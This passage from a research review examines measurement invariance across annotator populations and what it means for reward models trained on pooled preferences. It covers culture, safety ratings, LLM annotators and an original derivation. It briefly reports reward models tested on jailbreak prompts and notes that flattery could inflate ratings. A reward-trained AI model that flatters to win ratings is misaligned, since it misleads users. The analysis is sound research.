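LoRe's non-negative weights impose the same restriction as D1, while Reward Basis Decomposition allows reversals. On Eldagla and colleagues' simulated annotators, LoRe with one reward direction predicted 51% of choices and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 89%. With two directions, LoRe also reached 89%, because two opposite directions with non-negative weights can represent opposite tastes. D1 learns its own dimensions, so it can hide a reversal in a similar way. Higashi therefore also estimated each rater's weights directly from their ratings and checked the signs.

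| What people judged | Raters | Gain from D1 over D0 | Further gain from D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, arranged by similarity | 1,682 | 0.039 | 0.002 |
| Photographs (EVA dataset) | 175 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Artworks (LAPIS dataset) | 553 | 0.123 | 0.021 |
| Artworks, students in Japan and China | 129 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

The gains are increases in the correlation between predicted and actual judgments. For faces, changing the importance of shared dimensions was enough, and D3's personal offsets did not improve predictions for unseen faces in any dataset. In one dataset, 60 people each rated 5,500 faces for attractiveness, and nobody's weights pointed against the population's overall.

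The pattern was different for artworks. LAPIS raters differed most along an axis from abstract to figurative art, and 28% were on the opposite side from the population average. These raters didn't form a separate group, since scores on the axis had a single peak. The population average was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero, and a normal distribution with that average would put about 27% of people on the other side. Only 9.6% of raters had weights that, taken together, pointed in the opposite direction from the population's.

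The students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, and their differences were much smaller. Higashi reduced the LAPIS sample to the same size and still found a large gain from D1, so sample size doesn't explain the smaller differences. Culture might explain them, but so might age, recruitment or the rating scale.

The study came closest to a test between populations when Higashi trained the model on LAPIS raters and applied it to the students. D1 gained 0.043 over D0, more than the 0.028 it gained when trained on the students themselves, so the dimensions learned from one sample were evidently useful in the other. The result would fit equal loadings and a smaller factor variance among the students, which metric invariance permits. It doesn't establish equal loadings, though, because a few artworks could still relate to the dimensions differently in the two samples.

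People's positions in the four-dimensional space predicted their tastes much better than they predicted demographic traits. In one face dataset, the positions explained 71% of the variation in raters' preference for male or female faces. When used to sort raters into four groups defined by sex and sexual orientation, they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Sex, age, race and region of ancestry were similarly hard to predict in the other datasets Higashi examined. If this also holds for AI responses, average positions would differ little between such groups, though intercepts could still differ.

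None of the datasets contains judgments of language model responses. The only text is jokes. People agreed less about jokes than about anything else in the study, but allowing reversals still added at most 0.007, so low agreement doesn't imply that people reverse a shared dimension. Higashi developed the four models after analysing the first dataset, so the results need confirmation in new data, ideally with responses to the kinds of prompts users send to assistants.

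### Cultural background and safety ratings

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that recorded both the demographics and the geographic background of their raters. Only eight qualified. The study assigned raters to cultural zones on a map derived from the World Values Survey, such as Latin America or the Confucian zone, and fitted the model

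H_ij = β₀ + β_C · C_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

H_ij is rater i's score for item j, C_i is the rater's cultural zone, u_i is the rater's general strictness, v_j is the item's general harmfulness, and ε_ij is the residual. Saakyan and colleagues then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the model to test whether zone still mattered.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Variance between raters explained by zone, beyond demographics |
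|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | 18.5% |
| DICES-990 | Conversations with AI | 119 | 6.5% |
| D3 | Offensive text | 4,300 | 4.8% |
| Severity | Harmful topics | 1,400 | 3.2% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 2.1% (not significant) |
| CREHate | Toxic text | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| PRISM | Conversations with AI | 1,300 | 1.1% |
| DIVE | Generated images | 636 | None |

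Adding cultural zone improved the model in six of the eight datasets. On average, zone explained 4.6% of the variance in raters' general strictness, which is only part of the variation in the ratings. The largest share came from CulturalFrames, where raters from each culture judged different items, so the effect of zone may partly reflect differences between the items. Without that dataset, the average is 2.7%.

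The model can't test scalar invariance, because it adds the same amount to a zone's score on every item. A constant difference could mean that people in one zone see more harm or use the scale more strictly. Researchers would need a separate effect for each combination of zone and item to find a shift on particular items.

Saakyan and colleagues estimated how many items are culturally sensitive. They divided countries into four groups, according to whether their values are traditional or secular and whether they emphasise survival or self-expression. For each group, they estimated the probability that a majority would call an item unsafe. An item counted as sensitive if exactly one group would probably call it unsafe. In the four datasets with enough suitable items and a broad enough range of them, the share of sensitive items was between 10.9% and 13.9%. They conclude that roughly 10% of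 items could be wrongly labelled safe if nobody from the relevant culture rated them.

Some of these items may have been flagged by chance. Suppose two quadrants each supply five raters, and every rater has a 40% chance of calling an item unsafe. Under the study's rule, about 27% of such items would count as sensitive even though the quadrants don't differ. For items that only 10% of people consider unsafe, the figure is about 2%. Saakyan and colleagues found that a stricter threshold reduced the overall share of sensitive items to about 3%. Randomly reassigning raters to quadrants would show how much of the original 10% exceeds what chance would produce.

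A general difference in strictness could explain other differences. In D3, 289 of the 485 sensitive items were judged unsafe only by the quadrant with traditional and survival values. If people there are stricter about everything, items that fall just short of an "unsafe" majority elsewhere will reach one there. The 126 items judged unsafe only by the secular, self-expression quadrant don't fit this explanation. Unless they are due to chance, they suggest that intercepts shift differently from item to item, in which case full scalar invariance would fail.

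Severity may be the most suitable of these datasets for a direct test. It has only 66 topics, each rated by an average of 742 people across eight countries. Researchers could fit a multi-group factor model to data like these, with perceived severity as a factor, but the result would describe judgments of harm rather than preferences between responses.

There is also tentative evidence that loadings may differ. *Who and What?* (2026) examines how properties of a text and traits of its annotators affect labels for harmful language. About 40% of the effects that survived its selection procedure were interactions between the two, such as text length having a different effect among annotators from Egypt. If text properties affect answers more strongly in one country, it is doubtful that loadings are equal. But another effect for Egypt, involving abusive words, survived in only one half of the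 annotators, so individual effects may not replicate.

#### Reward models for individual countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on PRISM data from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. A general reward model predicted 58.6% of choices on average, and tuning it separately on each country's data raised the average to 62.1%. Accuracy improved in six countries but fell in South Africa.

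This gain may have little to do with nationality. Eldagla and colleagues raised accuracy on PRISM from 59.0% to 63.3% using a single direction for everyone, although they used a different model and split the data differently. To attribute the country models' gain to national preferences, researchers would need to compare each one with a model tuned on the same number of choices from other countries.

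Oh and colleagues also tried training only on choices that contradicted the general model, on the theory that these show what is distinctive about a country. The resulting models correctly predicted 46.9% of all choices in their own countries, which is worse than guessing. Many of the contradictory choices may be noise, since people changed about a third of their choices in the three-day retest. The experiment concerns average preferences, so it isn't direct evidence about any level of invariance.

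### Whose opinions reward models match

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the opinions of demographic groups. For each survey question, Elle had each model score every possible answer, then converted the rewards into a distribution in which answer c has probability exp(r_c) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all answers. A model counted as better aligned with a group when this distribution was closer to the group's answers.

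Alignment varied more between reward models than between groups. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another. On questions from American opinion surveys, however, the order of groups by alignment was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Adding a description of a group to the prompt did not reliably bring a model closer to that group's opinions.

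The consistent ranking could arise even if the models do not favour the same groups. Models with fairly flat rewards would all appear to match groups whose members disagree among themselves. For example, suppose a model gives both answers to a yes-or-no question equal rewards, so its distribution is 50–50. A group that splits 60–40 is closer to this than one that splits 90–10, whichever answer each group prefers.

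Measures of alignment compare a model's opinions with a group's, so even a perfect one would provide little evidence about invariance. A reward model can match two groups equally well even if they understand the questions differently, or match only one even if both understand them the same way. Most of Elle's data also date from 2024, so newer reward models may rank the groups differently.

### Reward models in other languages

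Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, found that English reward models work well in Korean, but did not test whether English and Korean speakers share preferences. They trained reward models on 86,000 English comparisons and on machine translations of them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. In all four target languages, the English-trained models performed better on average than those trained on translations, by 4.3 to 6.0 points with one underlying language model and by 2.6 to 4.3 with another.

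The translated comparisons kept their original labels, and the benchmark was itself translated from English, so no Korean annotators chose between the Korean responses. The result shows that the models represent a response and its translation similarly enough for preferences learned in English to carry over. This helps with the first step of an invariance test, which requires one embedding for all populations, but it is not evidence of invariance at any level. Transfer was also uneven. In Chinese, the English-trained models were 11 to 14 points worse on ordinary chat but made up for it on reasoning.

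Translation can shift intercepts even when an answer is objectively right or wrong. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) treats language models as test takers and looks for differential item functioning between English questions and their translations. Averaged over ten languages, 48% of the mathematics questions in one benchmark and 32% of the questions in a broader benchmark worked differently from the English originals. For an item of matching difficulty, the average shift across both benchmarks changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Because the test takers were models, these results are not evidence about human cultures, but they do give researchers a reason to check translated comparisons before attributing a shift to the annotators.

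A reward model can also respond to the superficial features of a culturally specific text instead of its cultural content. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared the effects of changing each, using 100 examples each from Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. The weaker reward models reacted more to the superficial changes. Embeddings from such models could make populations look alike by failing to capture the content on which people disagree.

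### Language models as annotators

Developers also train reward models on judgments from language models, so humans and models can be two annotator populations in the same dataset. The evidence against invariance between humans and models is more direct, although most of it comes from questionnaires.

Two groups' answers can have similar averages but different factor structures. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) simulated people's answers to a four-factor questionnaire. Average scores did not differ significantly between the simulated and real answers on any subscale, but the variances differed greatly. The four-factor model did not fit the simulated answers, so configural invariance failed. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) also tried to test invariance on simulated survey respondents, but its factor models did not converge reliably on the shorter subscales.

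*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares the loadings on a personality questionnaire between people and GPT-4. The statement about being inventive had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variance in people's answers to it but only about 6% in GPT-4's. This is evidence against metric invariance, but it comes from an old model that gave the same answer every time to 18 of the statements. Other ways of creating variation, such as assigning the model different personas, did not produce invariance either.

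Judging someone else's response is closer to what annotators do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and three language-model judges rate responses from 25 models. The human and judge ratings correlated at 0.51 on average across five qualities. For verbosity, the judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, while the human ratings correlated with it at 0.44. Most of this apparent difference in loadings could be noise, because the human averages had a reliability of just 0.31, and correcting for this raises 0.44 to about 0.79.

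A difference in responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user) is harder to explain this way. The 25 models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings, or about 0.26 after correcting the human ratings for unreliability. Models may share an idea of responsiveness that people do not, although Contreras treats the result as suggestive because it comes from one uncorrected test on 25 models.

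Language models also had trouble substituting for annotators from particular populations. Saakyan and colleagues asked four models, two of them trained on such judgments, to predict whether each cultural quadrant would consider an item unsafe. On D3, the only one of the three test datasets with ratings from all four quadrants, the models did not consistently beat a rule that always answers "unsafe". Fine-tuned models were more useful for finding items on which cultures might disagree, which could help researchers choose comparisons for human annotators to judge.

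## Whether comparison requires invariance

Most studies that compare populations' judgments of AI responses did not test for invariance first. Many methodologists believe that groups cannot be compared without invariance, while others consider the requirement mistaken or impossible to meet.

### The standard case

Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Comparative Research*, restate the usual position that researchers should rule out differences in what a concept means and in how single questions work before they call a difference between groups real. Some cultures, for example, understand happiness as an individual achievement and others as connectedness with other people. The editorial's example of a single question is a survey item about pride in one's country's social security system. The item failed an invariance test, and when researchers asked respondents what they understood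 by the term, the answers differed systematically between countries.

Psychologists seldom test for invariance. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (Maassen, D'Urso et al., 2025) reviewed 426 articles with open data and found 929 relevant comparisons between groups, experimental conditions or points in time. The original researchers had tested only 4% of these comparisons for invariance, and Maassen and colleagues could not reproduce any of the reported tests. They ran 174 new tests on data with enough statistical power. Scalar invariance held in 26% of the new tests, and invariance failed completely in 58%.

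Both sides can use these figures. If comparison requires invariance, many published differences between groups may partly reflect questions that work differently across those groups. But requiring a condition that fails about three times in four would also rule out much comparative research. The failure rate can't settle the matter because it doesn't show how much each reported difference would change if researchers corrected for the failure.

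### The Inglehart–Welzel values

The best-known dispute concerns the World Values Survey, whose two value dimensions come from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Zhang and colleagues used these dimensions to design AI responses that expressed different values, and Saakyan and colleagues grouped raters using a map based on them.

Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, traces the dispute to 2015, when Alemán and Woods tested whether the index of self-expression values was invariant across countries. Rudnev and Hermann Dülmer had tried something similar, but their factor models did not converge because there was "too much non-invariance". *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018) found that a related index, which measures support for freedom of choice and equal opportunities, was not invariant across countries or across Welzel's ten cultural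 zones. The index also combined value dimensions that relate differently to political outcomes such as effective democracy.

Welzel and Inglehart replied to Alemán and Woods in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), proposing to judge an index mainly by how it relates to outside variables rather than by how closely its questions relate to one another. In a response that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that the usual tests lead scholars to discard a measure even when it is strongly related to what it should predict.

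The defence also depends on whether the index is reflective or formative. Factor models are reflective: they treat the answers as reflections of an attitude, so the answers should correlate. In formative measurement, the answers are parts that make up the whole. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption, which researchers can add up from several kinds of drink whether or not people who drink beer also drink wine. If emancipative values are formative, weak correlations between the questions do not count against the index.

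Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values this way and ignore the drawbacks. A factor model predicts a pattern of correlations that can be tested against the data, whereas a sum predicts none. Adding up the answers also doesn't make them comparable. If the question about wine covered all alcohol in one language, the totals would be wrong even though nobody expected the parts to correlate.

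The consequences for the studies of AI preferences depend on how each one used the dimensions. Saakyan and colleagues only used them to sort raters into groups. A grouping can be useful if it helps predict ratings, and theirs did in six of eight datasets. Explaining a difference in ratings by the values a group is named for would be riskier, because a distorted score could put a country in the wrong group. Zhang and colleagues measured people by their choices among AI responses rather than by their answers to the original survey. Testing the survey questions therefore can't establish whether their measure is valid, and their prompts need a separate test.

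### Answers near the end of a scale

In 2021 Welzel and colleagues added a statistical objection, which they restated in *Against the Mainstream* (2023). They argue that non-invariance is an arithmetic artefact that arises when groups with different averages answer on a scale with fixed ends.

To see how this can happen, suppose annotators give two separate ratings from 1 to 7, one for how much they want an assistant to keep a friendly tone and one for how much they want it to ask how the user is coping. For each extra unit of desire for warmth, the friendly tone rating rises by 2 points until it reaches 7, and the asking rating rises by 1. In each country, a third of the annotators have each of the values shown, with no random variation.

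| Country | Desire for warmth | Friendly tone | Asking how the user is coping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 7 | 3, 4, 5 |

An annotator whose desire is 2 gives the same two ratings in either country, so the questions satisfy the general definition of invariance. But a straight line fitted to the ratings for friendly tone has a slope of 2 in A and only 0.5 in B, where most people give the top rating. The slope for the other question is 1 in both countries. No change of unit can turn slopes of 2 and 1 into slopes of 0.5 and 1, so the ordinary test rejects metric invariance.

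Meuleman and colleagues answer that factor models for ordered categories already deal with this. In the example, the underlying responses in B would be 6, 8 and 10. The last two lie above the top threshold, so the model predicts a rating of 7 for both. But if only ten of 1,000 annotators in B choose anything other than the top answer, the loading will be very uncertain whichever model researchers use.

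The artefact is real, but it comes from the linear model. Researchers have good reason to distrust a failed invariance test when only one group's answers cluster at one end of the scale. The artefact doesn't explain failures that remain in a model with thresholds, or shifts between groups whose answers lie well inside the scale.

Preference data are exposed to the same artefact if researchers code choices as 0 and 1 and fit an ordinary factor model. If two comparisons have loadings of 0.5 and an average annotator chooses the first response 95% of the time in both, rather than 50%, the correlation between the two choices falls by about three quarters, although the loadings haven't changed. The logistic model avoids this problem because its loadings apply to the log-odds, which have no upper limit.

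### Validation by outside criteria

In the talk *The mismeasure of culture*, Kusano (2025) argued that measures of culture need not be invariant if they relate to outside variables as expected at the group level. Kusano argued that the demand for invariance grew out of concern for fairness in high-stakes selection of individuals, such as admissions, and has little relevance to research that looks for differences between cultures. Kusano's example is the General System Justification Scale, a questionnaire about how fair and legitimate people consider their society. Critics had faulted the scale for lacking invariance, but Kusano maintains that outside evidence can still show that its differences between groups are meaningful.

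A correlation with an outside variable is useful evidence, but bias can produce it. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on an article by Kusano and colleagues that makes a similar case, agrees that invariance should not be a precondition for comparison. In its simulation, modelled on their data, shifted intercepts generally weakened the correlations between country scores and outside criteria and made them less stable. The correlations became too strong when the bias ran in the same direction as the attitude and were suppressed when it ran the other way.

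Suppose that countries' true positions on an attitude have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.3 with national income, and that a quirk of the questionnaire adds a bias with a standard deviation of 0.5, unrelated to the true positions.

| Correlation of the bias with income | Correlation of the observed scores with income |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | (0.3 + 0.4) / √1.25 ≈ 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.3 / √1.25 ≈ 0.27 |
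| −0.8 | (0.3 − 0.4) / √1.25 ≈ −0.09 |

A researcher who judged the questionnaire by its link to income would rate it highest in the first case, where bias accounts for more than half of the link. *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias* (2023) makes the same objection to Welzel and colleagues, who had pointed to the predictive power of emancipative values. Meuleman and colleagues add that the method is circular, because correlating countries' scores with anything assumes that the scores are comparable.

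Outside criteria are more convincing when they don't share the scores' likely sources of bias. If richer countries tend to use the upper end of rating scales, a correlation between scores and national income proves little. A correlation with something people do, such as joining a protest, would be harder to attribute to bias, though protest also depends on what a government allows.

### What a comparison means when invariance fails

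Another objection is that a failed test leaves several possible ways to compare the populations, and statistics alone can't determine which to use. Suppose the average annotator in each of three countries judges the same three pairs of responses, and each pair has a loading of 1 on warmth. The table gives their log-odds of choosing the warmer response.

| Comparison | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
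| 1. Advice on moving house | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Trouble at work | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. A parent's illness | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers who assume partial invariance usually trust the majority of indicators. Between A and B, two of the three comparisons show no gap, so people in both countries seem to want warmth equally. The same is true of B and C. But between A and C, two comparisons show a gap of 1, so people in C seem to want more warmth than people in A. These conclusions contradict each other because each is based on a different set of comparisons. Fitting all three countries together would force the factor means to be consistent, but the pairs could still depend on different anchors.

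Averaging the three comparisons avoids the contradiction and puts B 0.33 above A and C 0.33 above B. However, it gives a faulty comparison as much weight as a sound one. The log-odds for the comparison about the parent's illness would be the same whether the warmer response contains a phrase that sounds especially kind in B's language or people in B really want more comfort when someone is ill. In the first case, the researcher should leave the comparison out, but in the second, doing so would remove part of what the researcher meant to measure.

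Each method for handling non-invariance involves a decision about what to compare. Partial invariance and alignment favour solutions with a few large exceptions, the usual Bayesian method favours solutions with many small ones, and a plain average treats every comparison as equally relevant. Simulations can't show which method is best in general, because their designers decide what kind of exceptions to include. Defenders of testing can reply that the test is useful because it shows when researchers need to justify their choice of method. They need to do so only when scalar invariance fails, since all these methods estimate the same difference when it holds. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* takes a similar view, treating non-invariance as a reason to look for its causes rather than as a ban on further analysis.

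### What a passed test leaves open

Passing the test does not guarantee that groups are comparable either. Bratt objects to a 2023 review by Leitgöb and colleagues, which states that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared". The 2026 editorial states more cautiously that factor models can expose a mismatch with the data but can't prove that their assumptions hold.

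Bratt found a case in which the alignment test missed a known problem. The European Social Survey normally sends interviewers to ask people how much they trust others and their country's institutions. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in its tenth round let people fill in the questionnaire themselves. Reported trust fell in those countries and recovered when the interviewers returned, but there was no such drop in countries that had kept their interviewers. People probably give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer. Yet for social trust, alignment flagged only 6.9% of the parameters in the tenth round, compared with 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after. If the lack of an interviewer lowered all the answers by similar amounts, the whole drop would have appeared in the factor model as lower trust.

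#### Simple averages

Bratt mainly asked whether researchers can compare countries by simple averages when invariance fails. The data covered 546,954 respondents in 39 countries over 11 rounds, with three questions on social trust and three on political trust. Exact scalar invariance failed across countries, but the countries' simple averages still correlated at 0.98 or higher with factor scores that allowed for differences in individual questions. Welzel and colleagues had predicted a similar result, because random errors cancel when researchers average over many people.

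Bratt therefore recommends averages for describing countries, partly because readers understand them. But the averages made the estimates look more precise than the factor scores did, and Bratt advises against using them for individuals or in more complex analyses. They also did badly when Bratt followed political trust over time within Belgium, where they correlated with the factor scores at only 0.79.

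The high correlations depend partly on how much the countries differ. Suppose quirks of the questions add a bias with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each country's average. If the true averages have a standard deviation of 1, the biased averages correlate with them at 0.995. If the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation is 0.71. Annotator populations may be closer to the second case, since Zhang and colleagues found similar distributions of choices in all five countries they studied. Two methods can also agree closely while sharing a bias, such as the effect of removing the interviewer.

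#### Comparing individuals

Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, asks a question that matters more to someone assessing individuals. Scalar invariance means that two people with the same factor value have the same expected score. A practitioner sees only the scores, and wants to know whether two people with the same score have the same expected factor value. Often they don't. If A's factor mean is zero, the expected factor value of a person from B exceeds that of a person from A with the same score by

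κ_B (1 − ω_B) + (ω_B − ω_A) C

Here κ_B is the factor mean in B, and ω is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the factor, a measure of reliability. C is how far the score lies above A's average, converted into units of the factor.

Suppose the reliability is 0.7 in both countries and people in B want 0.5 more warmth on average. An annotator in B then has an expected desire for warmth that is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 higher than that of an annotator in the other country with the same score. The score is not fully reliable, so the population average gives further evidence about what the person wants. Meredith recommended strict invariance for fairness to individuals, but even strict invariance doesn't remove this gap when the factor means differ. The gap can also be zero without scalar invariance, but only through a coincidence among the parameters that Sočan considers unlikely.

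The effect can be small in practice. Sočan reanalysed a ten-question resilience scale with scores from 0 to 40. The more educated group had a factor mean 0.34 higher than the less educated group, and the reliabilities were 0.79 and 0.84 respectively. People with the same score but different education levels differed in expected resilience by more than 0.2 standard deviations, Sočan's tentative limit for a negligible bias, only at scores of 12 or lower.

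### Describing populations and training a reward model

None of these writers discusses reward models, so applying their arguments here takes some further reasoning. The need for invariance depends on whether researchers want to describe what populations prefer or train a model on their choices.

The claim that people in B want more warmth than people in A is an ordinary group comparison, and the critics' advice suits it well. Researchers can state which comparisons the claim covers, report a plain average alongside the partial invariance result, and look for outside evidence. If both methods give a similar difference, a failed test of exact invariance is not a reason to discard the result. If they disagree, the individual comparisons are more informative than any single number.

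Training a reward model doesn't require comparing populations. A developer who fits a separate model to each country's choices never puts people from countries A and B on a common scale, so needs no invariance between them. Pooled training does need invariance, because the model uses choices from A to predict choices in B. Showing that averages can be compared meaningfully without invariance would not show that this kind of prediction can do without it.

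Scoring errors that cancel in a country's average can matter a great deal in a training target, because the language model learns to produce whatever scores highest. Suppose 100 equally good responses have scores for people in B that contain independent errors averaging zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their average score is almost correct, but the highest-scoring response is overrated by about 1.25 on average, because it is the one with the largest positive error.

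Outside criteria remain useful, but accuracy on held-out choices is not one of them, because the annotators made those choices in answer to the same question. High accuracy could mean only that the model has learned what they call "helpful", whether or not that is what they want from an assistant. Whether users later followed the advice and found that it worked could be better evidence. Return visits are a weaker criterion because flattery might raise both ratings and visits, and so raise the correlation between them, as the bias did in the income example.

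Developers could also treat quality as formative, defining a good response as a weighted sum of parts such as accuracy, safety and warmth. These parts wouldn't need to correlate in any population. Developers would still have to check that people understand each part the same way, and they would have to choose the weights openly instead of letting the largest group of annotators determine them.

Sočan's result matters for personalised reward models, which often have only a few choices from each user. If the reliability is 0.4 and people in B want 0.5 more warmth on average than people in A, two users who made identical choices, one from each population, differ by 0.30 in their expected desire for warmth. Using a person's country would then improve predictions on average, but it would also give people who expressed the same preferences different responses because of where they live. The developer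 has to decide whether that is acceptable, even if the test finds perfect invariance.

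## What partial invariance means for reward models trained on pooled data

A reward model trained on pooled choices has one reward head, even if training on each population's choices separately would produce different heads. A failed invariance test is useful to a developer if it shows how wrong the shared head is, for which populations, and how to correct it.

### What pooled training estimates

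The derivation below needs only the training loss and one approximation. It does not come from a published study.

Suppose population g supplies a share π_g of all choices, and its annotators choose as if they had the reward head w_g. Pooled training fits one head, w, to everyone. At the best fit, the gradient of the loss is zero:

Σ_g π_g E_g[ (σ(w_g · Δ) − σ(w · Δ)) Δ ] = 0

Here E_g is the average over the comparisons that population g judged. For small log-odds, σ(z) is close to ½ + z/4. The halves cancel, which leaves

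w ≈ ( Σ_g π_g S_g )⁻¹ Σ_g π_g S_g w_g, with S_g = E_g[ΔΔᵀ]

The matrix S_g describes how much the two responses in population g's comparisons differ along each direction. If all populations judge the same comparisons, S_g is the same for each and cancels, so the pooled head is the average of the populations' heads, weighted by the number of choices each supplied.

This example uses two directions, information and formality. Population A supplies 70% of the choices and prefers formal responses, while population B supplies 30% and prefers informal ones. Both value information equally. The last column gives the reward difference for Δ = (0.2, −0.5), where the first response is slightly more informative and clearly less formal.

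| Head | Information | Formality | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 1 | 0.8 | −0.20 |
| Population B | 1 | −0.8 | 0.60 |
| Pooled, same comparisons | 1 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Pooled, A's comparisons vary less in formality | 1 | −0.21 | 0.31 |

With the same comparisons, the pooled head ranks the first response higher, even though people in A, who supplied 70% of the choices, tend to prefer the second. This ranking matches the pooled data. People in A choose the first response 45% of the time and people in B choose it 65% of the time, so it wins 51% of all choices. B's stronger preference outweighs A's larger share of the choices.

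In the last row, people's preferences and the shares are unchanged, but the responses shown to A differ only half as much in formality. S is diag(1, 0.25) for A and diag(1, 1) for B, so the weight on formality becomes

(0.7 × 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 1 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ −0.21

The pooled model now rewards informality, even though the larger population prefers formality. This happens whenever the spread in formality among A's comparisons is less than about 65% of the spread among B's. A developer could cause this by accident, for example by sampling A's responses independently from one model while asking for diverse responses for B. The sign does not depend on the approximation, and a more exact calculation for normally distributed Δ gives about −0.18.

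### Strong preferences and hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that if every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared and the model can give any response any score, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of being preferred to another response.

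For small log-odds, this ranking agrees with the weighted average of the populations' rewards, because each probability is then about ½ plus a quarter of the reward difference. Strong preferences break the agreement, since a probability cannot exceed 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Information about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students, slightly inconveniences most users and greatly helps the rest. Suppose it lowers the reward by 0.6 for 80% of users and raises it by 5 for the other 20%. The average reward rises by 0.52, but only 48% of choices favour the information, so the reward model learns to leave it out.

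One experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues resembles a dataset in which two populations understand the question differently. Anthropic had told annotators to choose the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers tested reward models trained on this data on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness half and 25% for a model trained on both.

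Distributional preference learning estimates a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. Developers can then calculate how much of the variation in reward the responses themselves explain, even if nobody recorded which population each annotator belonged to. In one version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. But erratic answers can also lower the share, so a low share does not show that people differ in their values or in how they understand the question.

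### Which failures reach the reward head

The earlier comparison of reward heads showed that populations can need different heads even when invariance holds. In the low-rank model, population g has the head V(w̄ + α_g), where α_g is its average departure from the common weights. Passing the invariance test means that all populations can share one set of directions, but pooled training also averages their heads, and the averaged head may not suit every population.

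#### Weights that differ in size

If people in B answer more erratically than people in A, all of B's fitted weights might be half as large as A's. If both groups judge the same comparisons, with the same 70–30 split, the pooled head's weights are 0.85 times A's. The pooled head then ranks responses as A's does, and only the predicted probabilities change.

When the populations judge the same comparisons, the pooled model also preserves any ranking on which they agree. Its reward difference is an average of theirs, so it is positive if both are positive. This can fail when the populations judge different material. Suppose A has the head (1, 0.5), B has (0.5, 0.2), and they supply equal numbers of choices. A's comparisons vary mostly along the first direction, with S = diag(1, 0.1), and B's mostly along the second, with S = diag(0.1, 1). The pooled head is about (0.95, 0.23), because it takes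 its first weight mainly from A and its second mainly from B. For Δ = (−0.3, 1), the reward difference is 0.20 in A and 0.05 in B but −0.06 in the pooled model, which therefore ranks the two responses in the opposite order from both populations.

This is a small case of a known problem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats annotators as voters and shows that the Bradley–Terry model and its broad generalisations fail basic requirements for a voting rule. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) explains that a linear reward can contradict a majority preference and even a unanimous one. It reports that comparisons spread evenly over all directions restore agreement with unanimous preferences but not with majorities. Both results match the examples here.

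#### A loading that changes sign

A reversed loading may leave the pooled head unchanged but cause errors in a personalised model. For example, in a comparison between a casual apology and a formal one, suppose people in A who want more warmth than average choose the casual apology, while people in B who want more warmth choose the formal one, so the loadings are 1 and −1. If the two groups' average choices are the same, the pooled head does not change. A model with shared loadings, however, estimates a loading of about 0.7(1) + 0.3(−1) = 0.4. It then treats a casual choice by someone in B as evidence that they want more warmth, when it is evidence that they want less. Further comparisons of the same kind would make the model more confident in the wrong estimate.

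#### Single comparisons that shift

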